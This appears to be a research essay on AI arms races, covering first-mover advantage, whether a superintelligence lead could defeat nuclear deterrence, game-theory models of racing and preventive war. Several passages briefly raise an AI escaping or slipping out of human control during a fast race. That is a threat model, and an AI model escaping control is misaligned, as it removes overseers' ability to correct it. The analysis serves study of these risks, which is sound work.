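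Executives may also start out with too much faith in being first. Bolton (2007), in *Believing in First Mover Advantage*, surveyed 4,819 managers, almost half of them presidents or chief executives. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that first movers have a significant advantage was 4.71, somewhat above the midpoint. Those who read more business magazines agreed more strongly. In the leading American business publications, 61% of articles that mentioned first movers also used the word "advantage", compared with 25% to 31% in academic journals. Reading these articles may not have caused the managers' belief, and their moderate agreement does not prove them wrong. But in Bolton's experiments, the belief was hard to change, even with evidence against it.

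Investors have sometimes doubted that spending on AI would pay off. On 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 seemed to match American models at lower cost, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value. The shares recovered within months. Investors had feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, so the fall is better evidence about the value of computing power than about who would win.

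### Why the record may not carry over

Most commercial leads have been temporary, and those that lasted usually had some identifiable protection or a leader that kept investing. This history is a good starting point for judging an AI company's lead, but much of it depends on conditions that AI could change.

Followers have often won because the technology shifted and the pioneer was slow to respond. If the leader's own AI finds the next technology first, a shift would no longer give outsiders a chance to overtake it. Free-riding could become harder too. Imitators learn from products they can buy and from employees who change jobs, but they would learn much less from an AI that its owner uses only for its own research.

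The closest precedent for a technology that improves itself is the learning curve, in which a firm gets better at making something as it makes more of it. Learning alone has rarely been enough to keep rivals out. Lieberman found that late entrants got into 39 chemical industries despite strong learning effects, because knowledge of the production processes spread. But people did the learning in those plants, and they could leave or share what they knew. Their learning also reduced the cost of a chemical without speeding up the invention of better ones.

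Ding's argument also depends on the time it takes to train engineers to use a general-purpose technology, which is largely why such technologies have spread slowly. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. If AI systems could do the engineering needed to install AI, a country with few specialists could adopt it much faster than expected from the number of engineers its universities train. That would help a follower with access to good models, but it would also let the leader benefit from its lead sooner.

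Even a lead of typical length might be long enough to be decisive. Post-war pioneers typically led for five years, while a project in Bostrom's example needs only twelve months to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence.

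## Whether an AI lead could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

A government that reached superintelligence some months before anyone else would still have to deal with countries that can destroy its cities. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and 2% as many as China. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small could not have held out against a determined major power unless it was allied with another. Today nobody can safely invade North Korea because it has nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon draws this contrast in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

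North Korea is protected by its second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Nuclear states secure this ability mostly by hiding weapons in submarines or on missile launchers that move by road. *AI and ISR*, an online essay, explains that an attacker that can't find all the weapons can't destroy them all, so it has little reason to try.

A nuclear-armed rival is the hardest test of whether an AI lead is militarily decisive, because an attacker may lose several cities even if its attack is 99% successful. In a conventional war, the stronger side can often win even if the weaker side cares more about the outcome. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un would plausibly accept more risk to stay in power than any foreign government would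 to remove him.

### The case that AI could do it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would pass this test. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

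Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20-to-30-year lead the coalition had in the Gulf War. But American models have recently led Chinese ones by only three to seven months, which at that pace would equal about two and a half to six years.

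Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors could locate mobile launchers and the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance. After a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough, perhaps because superhuman hacking could shut down the rival's armed forces before the leader had built much new equipment.

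His evidence on missile defence is thin. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%. At that rate three missiles still get through, which would be catastrophic if they were nuclear, though only a minor problem with conventional explosives.

In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues gave a narrower version of the argument. In their illustration, which is not a forecast, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deploys, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. These submarines belong to the country that is ahead in AI, so that country may also be undermining its own deterrent if it speeds up this science.

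### Fearon's reply

Fearon doubts that AI, even AGI or superintelligence, will overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that if people may imagine any ability that physics allows, they can always invent a threat that no defence would stop, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere at once. He therefore asks what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

A state that fears hacking can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks more rigorously than it does now. It can protect messages that have to travel by radio by combining encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable these systems only temporarily, so the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

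An attacker that uses bombs has to destroy submarines, lorries, aircraft and buried stores at about the same time. The defender can make this harder with cheap decoys, or by moving its weapons somewhere hard to reach. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where enemy navies can't reach them. The defender can also make some decisions at random. If a general decides by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence, however great, can predict what he will do, because it lacks the necessary information about the toss. But randomising hides only the decision, and a good enough sensor could still find a launcher once it is on the road.

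Fearon's point about testing is harder to answer. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day and they see what goes wrong, but a disarming strike would happen only once and depend on thousands of uncertain steps. Although AI could simulate the strike, the simulation would rest on assumptions about the enemy that nobody can fully check in advance, so a leader would struggle to tell whether the forecast was reliable.

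A state can also deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. If its rival had a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small devices into the rival's cities and leave them there, perhaps using drug smugglers' routes. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

### Why more sensors may not be enough

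Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. The answer depends largely on sensor fusion, the combining of data from satellites, radar, sonar and other sources into one picture. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains why Geist thinks extra data won't solve the problem. Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant disinformation. An analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore but can't get one from the data, because any evidence about their reliability may be unreliable too.

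The other obstacle is computational complexity, the way the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If each of 30 radar contacts could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a billion possible combinations. With 60 contacts, there are about a billion billion. A computer can avoid trying them all if it can judge each contact separately, but in the worst case it has to try them all and finishes long after the launchers have moved.

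Lin points out that real battlefields may seldom present the worst case, and that approximate answers often take far less computing. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI because its results mostly concern fully general solutions to a problem. The objection weakens any claim that mathematics alone guarantees the safety of submarines. But approximate answers are less useful against nuclear forces than in most wars. A government that has located 95% of the enemy's nuclear missiles still can't safely attack, even though locating the same share of the enemy's tanks would probably be enough for an army to win a battle.

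The defender can also try to make the attacker's problem harder. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures in simulations. Geist therefore expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. Karadeniz (2025), in another review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI systems for confusing an enemy about what is happening. A later RAND report on which Geist worked, described in Burdette (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the American armed forces use AI for deception and for mass, meaning large numbers of weapons. Using AI for mass would benefit a leader with robot factories more than a follower.

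In the RAND working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon also looked for limits that would apply to any computer. According to Fearon, they discuss limits from computational complexity and the laws of physics. Such limits can rule out an impossible machine, but no law of physics guarantees that a submarine will stay hidden. That depends on how much noise it makes and how good the sensors are.

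### Where the reply is weaker

Fearon treats a disarming strike and a missile shield as alternatives, each of which would have to be almost perfect. An attacker with both could succeed even if each were less reliable. Suppose a strike has a 99% chance of destroying each enemy warhead, defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one that survives, and all these outcomes are independent. The table gives the chance that no warhead gets through.

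| Rival's warheads | Strike alone | Strike and defences |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 1,500 | Almost zero | 22% |

Nobody has shown that AI could reach these success rates. Real failures would also come in clusters, since a submarine that escapes detection keeps all its missiles. Few leaders would accept an 18% chance of losing at least one city. Still, the combination helps the attacker a great deal. The best answer to it is Fearon's smuggled bombs, which might get past both parts.

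Small arsenals are more vulnerable. Fearon's conclusion applies to states with "well-postured" forces, and a country that keeps twenty missiles at known bases might lose its deterrent to a lead that would barely weaken Russia's. His argument doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons unless a nuclear-armed ally will take risks for them. The leader in AI might therefore be able to dominate much of the world and still fall short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

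Deterrence could also erode slowly. Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, but he expects the threatened state to respond and thinks few leaders would attack on slightly better odds. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Horowitz (2026) suggests that the less confidence nuclear states have in their second strike, the more likely they are to integrate AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. Some countermeasures are dangerous too. Hiding bombs in a rival's cities might preserve deterrence, but a war could start if the rival found one.

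Fearon's reply also depends on the weaker state noticing the threat and adapting in time. That state could print new code tables in weeks and build decoys in months, but new submarines take many years. It would probably have some warning if factories were turning out millions of drones, but it might have none if its rival secretly improved its hacking or its analysis of existing sensor data.

Deterrence covers only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep. Fearon's main claim is about invasion and other threats to vital interests, and he accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory. He also thinks a Chinese lead in targeting could help Beijing disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state with an AI lead might use cyberattacks and small seizures to win a series of concessions, each too small for the loser to fight a nuclear war over. The record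 of such coercion is discouraging, since the United States has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. But it is a more realistic use of an AI lead than conquest.

Fearon has no defence against some hypothetical abilities. If AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, he is "not sure what could be done". Aschenbrenner allows for weapons that nobody can yet imagine. A claim about an undescribed weapon is impossible to refute, but it is a poor basis for a decision because nobody can say how many months of lead it would take to build one. Still, the possibility means that Fearon goes too far when he concludes that AGI "will not" end the nuclear revolution. His arguments support the more cautious "not likely" that he uses elsewhere.

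### How far ahead is far enough

Even if a future AI could defeat today's nuclear forces, the follower would by then have better AI too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a series of levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that AI at some level will defeat AI at any lower level, even the one just below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it plausible that the leader would have to be much further ahead, for example at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to convert them into months.

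They think AI might well find hidden warheads and submarines, and that even a mistaken belief that a rival could do this would push states towards keeping their forces ready to launch at short notice. But they doubt that anyone can get far enough ahead. They report that AI companies' security is generally thought to reach only the second or third of five levels, where the fifth is enough to stop the best-resourced states. A follower that stole the leader's model could use it to design its own decoys and codes. Followers might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the gap became too wide.

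An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a gap of many capability levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a fast process would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government would have the advantage. That is a good reason to fear an explosion, but it doesn't show that a leader who kept control would fail to overcome a nuclear-armed rival. They call their considerations inconclusive and lower their estimate of the expected benefits of racing only modestly.

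### What a leader could check

If advisers say that AI has overcome a rival's deterrent, a leader could test parts of the claim at home. The navy could have the AI hunt for the country's own submarines without telling it where they are. If the AI failed, it would be unlikely to find the rival's. If it succeeded, the leader would learn that the country's own submarines may soon be in danger. Security services could try to smuggle dummy devices past their own border controls and count how many got through.

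Checking whether the AI has found all of the rival's weapons is harder. One method, which biologists use to count wildlife, is to search twice with independent sensors and compare the lists. Suppose one search finds 50 launchers, the other finds 48, and 40 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 48 / 40 = 60. The two lists together contain 58, so about two launchers are missing. This works only if the searches are independent. A launcher in a deep tunnel may escape both, and a competent enemy would try to hide its launchers where both searches would miss them. Decoys would also add false launchers to the lists.

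The target lists would also have to stay accurate for every weapon until the moment of attack, though the rival could move them at any time. A leader should ask how many warheads the advisers expect to survive, and what they would have noticed by now if the true number were ten times higher. If their only evidence is a simulation by the same AI that found the targets, the leader has no independent reason to believe their estimate.

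## Game-theory models of racing

A leader who can't verify that a lead will be decisive still has to decide whether to race. One simple rule is to race if the added chance of winning, times the value of winning, exceeds the added chance of catastrophe, times the harm it would do. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of winning by 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe by 0.05, and that a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm. Under this rule, winning must be worth more than 0.05 × 10 / 0.3, or about 1.67 units, to justify racing. A leader who values winning at 2 units will race, but if the true value is 1.5, that is a mistake caused by overestimating the value of winning by a third.

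The value of winning here is the difference in value between coming first and second, so it depends on the chance that the lead will be decisive. Suppose lasting dominance is worth 10 and a lead that erodes is worth nothing. If dominance requires five independent conditions, each estimated to be 70% likely, the chance of dominance is 16.8%. The prize is worth 1.68, which is just enough to justify racing. If one of the five estimates falls to 65%, the prize is worth 1.56 and the leader should hold back.

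This rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, so its models include both sides' choices. Analysts usually solve these models for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

### Trading safety for speed

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

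A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival builds a working AI, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Enmity therefore measures how much a team loses by coming second instead of first.

Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the spread of capabilities. Winning instead of losing is worth se, where e is the level of enmity. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. It stops lowering s when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More enmity and more teams both reduce safety. A wider spread of capabilities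 increases it, because lowering safety then seldom changes who wins.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

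Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in this model because it lets teams see when the race is close. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.25, its safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. With full enmity and a lead of 1 or more, it takes no risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risk, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. The last row shows an exception, where capability matters little, enmity is low, and it is safer for teams to know about each other than only about themselves.

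On this model, publishing how few months separate American and Chinese systems might make the race more dangerous. But the model assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that certainty with a probability that depends on a parameter m. A state that is 0.5 ahead in performance wins 73% of the time when m is 2 and 99% of the time when m is 10. The paper calls m "decisiveness", but it describes how reliably a small lead wins the race, not what the winner can do afterwards.

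Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high. Otherwise, the danger when states discover they are close is smaller than the benefit when they discover they are far apart and relax. They quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. AI research is unpredictable and the leading model changes often, so m is probably not very high. If so, the case for withholding information from rivals is weaker than the original model suggests.

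### Close races and lopsided ones

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race in which capabilities are public always becomes safer as the lead grows. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a later model in which a larger lead can also make a race more dangerous.

In the model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology and can reach three levels of knowledge. A state at the third level can use the technology safely and is certain to win. Before reaching that level, a state can wait or use what it has. The most powerful version it can build gives it a better chance of winning than a weaker version it understands better, but also a higher risk of disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

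Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard has no older version to fall back on, so anything it uses carries the full risk. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard's technology is too crude to win, it waits. Catching up then usually makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard starts using the technology. But if enmity is high and the crude version has a decent chance of working, the laggard uses it immediately. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race, in which people far behind give up, while those less far behind may cheat because they have no other way to win.

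The "as large of a lead as possible" that Sullivan wanted in 2022 could therefore make a rival either give up or gamble, depending largely on how bad the rival thinks losing would be. Bessent's claim that nothing would matter if China won amounts to setting e close to 1. If Chinese leaders feel the same about an American victory, and have technology that is nearly good enough, they are the kind of laggard that gambles in the model.

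In the model, small improvements in safety can also make the race more dangerous. In an example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Slightly above 17%, the laggard can hold back, so reducing the risk from just above that level to just below it would increase the overall danger. Large improvements still help, and so do small ones when enmity is so high that both states would use the technology anyway.

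### When both sides prefer a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. The model uses the frontrunner's lead in capability (Δ), the uncertainty about the outcome (σ), the winner's advantage (W) and the cost of catastrophe (C). Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which costs both sides C, while a state that pauses and later wins causes none.

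If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and a larger σ means that chance matters more. A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If Δ and σ are both 0.1, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time when both make the same choice. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, or the frontrunner's from 73% to 92%.

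With W = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the frontrunner's first in each pair:

| Choices | C = 2 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Only the laggard races | 0.19 / 0.34 | −0.09 / 0.06 |
| Only the frontrunner races | 0.51 / −0.20 | 0.09 / −0.62 |
| Both race | 0.32 / −0.07 | −0.13 / −0.52 |

The laggard's 0.34, for example, is 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2).

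When C is 2, the laggard does better by racing whatever the frontrunner does. The frontrunner would rather pause if the laggard did too, but it can see that the laggard will race, so it races as well. Both end up worse off than if they had paused. When C is 5, the frontrunner does better by pausing whatever the laggard does. The laggard then gets 0.27 by pausing and 0.06 by racing, so both pause without needing a treaty.

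The size of the prize can also reverse the outcome. If C stays at 2, both states race when W is above about 0.79, and both pause when it is below about 0.57. Between those values, either outcome is stable, and which one they reach depends on trust. Two governments could agree about the danger of superintelligence and still race because both overestimate what the winner will gain.

Too much certainty about who will win, or overprecision, can also cause a race, even if nobody overrates the prize. With C at 2 and W at 1, doubling the uncertainty σ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes both states pause, because the extra 0.15 then changes the odds less. A larger lead does not necessarily make both pause. If σ stays at 0.1 and the lead Δ rises to 0.2, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard still races, much like the gambling laggard described by Stafford and colleagues.

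The model probably overstates the value of a moratorium, because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for decades, or end before anyone had learned to make the technology safe. The paper also describes σ as partly uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations someone always builds it.

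Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see a loss of control as very damaging. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But the decision to race depends more on the beliefs of a few leaders than on wider concern. Trump has since revoked Biden's order, which shows how easily a government's view of the danger can change back.

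### Two RAND models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a model with even fewer quantities. Two equal countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both incur an expected loss of c. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5.

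The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Each country then does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither accelerated. If x is 0.2 and c is 0.5, A − B must exceed 1.67 for this to happen, as in the opening example. Below that value, they are in a coordination game, in which each country prefers to be cautious if it expects its rival to be cautious.

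Even then, mutual acceleration remains stable. The RAND model applies the cost c once, however many countries accelerate, so a country whose rival is already accelerating adds no risk by joining in. A cautious country therefore never pauses while its rival accelerates. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so the frontrunner can reduce it by pausing while the laggard races, and sometimes does.

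Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, with countries earning some income from AI in each. Suppose A − B is 4, so the net attraction of accelerating alone is 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.7. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn only about 0.08 more per round than accelerating alone to keep both countries cautious. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 0.7 more. Leaders who think AGI is close will therefore find restraint much harder. A country may also earn more per round by accelerating alone than by staying cautious. The countries could then stay cautious only by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other did, and they can't carry out that threat unless they can detect cheating.

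The model also assumes that being first (A) is better than being second (B). When a follower can copy more from the leader, B is closer to A and countries have less reason to race. If B were larger than A, each country would rather the other paid to get there first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by Philip Root, also at RAND, adds sabotage to the possible choices. It starts with a single round in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each sabotages the other. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from AGI, repeated rounds, and the option to strike first. Each addition makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

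Repetition can support cooperation in one of the two RAND models but makes rivalry worse in the other, Root's. States in Root's model can spend each round damaging one another, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Anyone who expects rivals to learn to cooperate as the race goes on needs to explain why they won't use the time for sabotage.

Companies face similar incentives. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more they favor speed over safety. They may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good on average, because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would hurt them anyway. So a company may spend heavily on AGI because it believes its competitors won't stop, even if it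 doesn't believe the prize is worth the risk. The model also helps explain why some executives ask for regulation while they race, since a rule that slows every company wouldn't make their own company fall behind.

### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises behind the case for a US race, but argue that they make racing a bad idea. The premises are that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to the first state that has it, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing under these conditions creates three dangers.

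A rival that understood the importance of superintelligence would treat an American project to build it as a threat to its existence and might attack. If spies could steal the technology, the rival would keep up and the United States would gain little. If they couldn't, the rival would have more reason to use force. The United States could avoid an attack if the rival failed to see the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no one to race against. The United States could also hide the project, but that would be very difficult at that scale. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

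The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped. It would also have to improve very quickly to outpace rivals, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The third danger is that whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign states, so an American victory might end American democracy.

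The first two arguments are stronger than the third, because an authoritarian leader might welcome the concentrated power that may worry a president who cares about the constitution. Katzke and Futerman assume that states race only for their own security. A state that wanted dominance for its own sake might race because its rival had not yet understood what was at stake.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. From their description, a state that races alone should get 2 and the one that held back 0. (Read in the usual order, their payoff table gives these two numbers to the wrong states, which would make restraint best in every case.)

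Suppose a leader doubts that the rival will hold back and puts the chance that it will at q. Restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even a very suspicious leader should then hold back. But this result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. The paper claims that its analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, and the two equilibria do remain. If mutual restraint is worth only 2.1, however, the leader must be about 91% sure that the rival will hold back for restraint to be better.

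Another example in the same paper supports the same conclusion. American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, these figures alone would lead them to build it. They would hold back only if they were at least 90% confident that China would too.

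The example leaves out war, the first danger the paper names. If building superintelligence also carried a chance of disastrous war above about 11%, the total risk from racing would exceed 20% and the leader should hold back. The argument therefore shows that a leader who expects a decisive advantage has to account for the rival's reaction, and that doing so can reverse the decision even when trust is low. It doesn't show that racing is always self-defeating.

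Katzke and Futerman want states to build trust by verifying that nobody has a superintelligence project, and they expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, because leading companies now develop their unreleased models alongside their commercial ones. An inspector could count chips and measure electricity use, but would find it harder to establish what the chips were being used for.

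### How much depends on winner-take-all

In every model that gives a formula for the danger, the danger depends on the gap between the value of coming first and the value of coming second. If this gap (e, W or A − B, depending on the model) is zero, no state has a reason to cut corners. The models differ in how large the gap has to be to give a state that reason.

| Result | Prize it requires |
|---|---|
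| Teams cut safety to win (Armstrong and colleagues) | Can be well short of winner-take-all; the risk grows with e |
| A capable laggard gambles (Stafford and colleagues) | Large, but not total |
| Both race when C = 2 and Δ = σ = 0.1 (Roussel and colleagues) | Nearly total: W above 0.79 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (Abraham and colleagues) | A − B above c/(0.5 − x) |
| Racing defeats itself (Katzke and Futerman) | Total: a decisive military advantage |

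If superintelligence gives only a modest advantage, as in the last row, Katzke and Futerman's argument no longer applies, but neither does the argument for racing that they criticise. They accept that a state could seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

The finding that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on another kind of winner-take-all, in which the side with a small lead is almost certain to finish first. This is separate from how much the winner gains, since a state could be sure to finish first and still gain little from it.

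Most of these models also end when one side wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If the follower is only a few months behind and each system independently has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 28%. A leader who races because the rival is careless would then have to finish first and also stop the rival from completing its own system.

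## The logic of preventive attack

A leader may have to attack a rival to stop it from completing its own AI system. The rival can also attack first, while the leader's system is still unfinished. But both sides lose something by fighting, so they should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war. Suppose one state has an 80% chance of winning a war over a territory, and the fighting would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. On average, the stronger state would get 72% of the original value by fighting and the weaker one 18%. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 72% and 82% leaves both better off than fighting would.

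In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon argues that one reason states fight is that each side knows things about itself that it can't or won't share. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew their own army better than the Russians did, but telling the Russians how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

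### Why a promise is not enough

The other reason is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, even if they know everything about each other. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can rely on the other's promise, and repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't punish the one who broke the promise.

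The gunslingers' problem leads to preemptive attack, because each gains by shooting first. A state attacks preventively because it fears what a rival will do once the rival is stronger. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, and the declining state would like to believe it. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise won't bind the rising state once it is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still can.

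In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that both cases involve a large, rapid shift in power. A state that decides not to strike first gives its opponent the advantage of doing so, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Powell also warns against assuming that better information prevents war. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but by 1939 it had learned enough to conclude that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him.

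### A condition for attacking

A simple model shows how large a shift in power has to be for a preventive attack to make sense. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a disputed region. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ today and p₂ from the next period on. The winner keeps everything, and war lowers the declining state's payoff by c in every period from then on. That state gives each period d times the weight of the one before, with d below 1.

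If the declining state fights now, it gets p₁ − c per period on average. If it waits, the most the rising state can do today is concede everything, which is worth 1. Once the rising state is strong, it concedes only enough to prevent a war at that point. That is p₂ − c, or nothing if p₂ − c is negative. The first period makes up 1 − d of the total weight and all later periods together make up d. The declining state therefore attacks if

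p₁ − c > (1 − d) + d × max(p₂ − c, 0)

Suppose d is 0.9, c is 0.2 and p₁ is 0.6, so attacking is worth 0.4. If p₂ is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the state attacks. If p₂ is 0.55, waiting is worth 0.415, and it waits. The tipping point is a p₂ of about 0.53, so a fall of seven percentage points from p₁ to p₂ is enough to cause a war, even though the rival has just offered everything it has.

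The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 60% to 50% takes two periods, with 55% in between, there is no war. In the first period, the state tolerates the fall because it is only to 55%. In the second, attacking is worth 0.35, while waiting is worth up to 0.37 if the rival concedes enough. A lead that grows over many years gives the two sides time to keep adjusting their bargain, but an intelligence explosion might not.

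The result also depends on how much the rising state will take once it is strong. In the example, it takes as much as it can without provoking a war. Powell instead assumes that it can credibly promise to give up everything except what it could get by fighting. If the rising state also loses 0.2 by going to war, the declining state could then keep p₂ + 0.2 in each later period. It would attack only if it expected its chance of winning to fall below about 13%.

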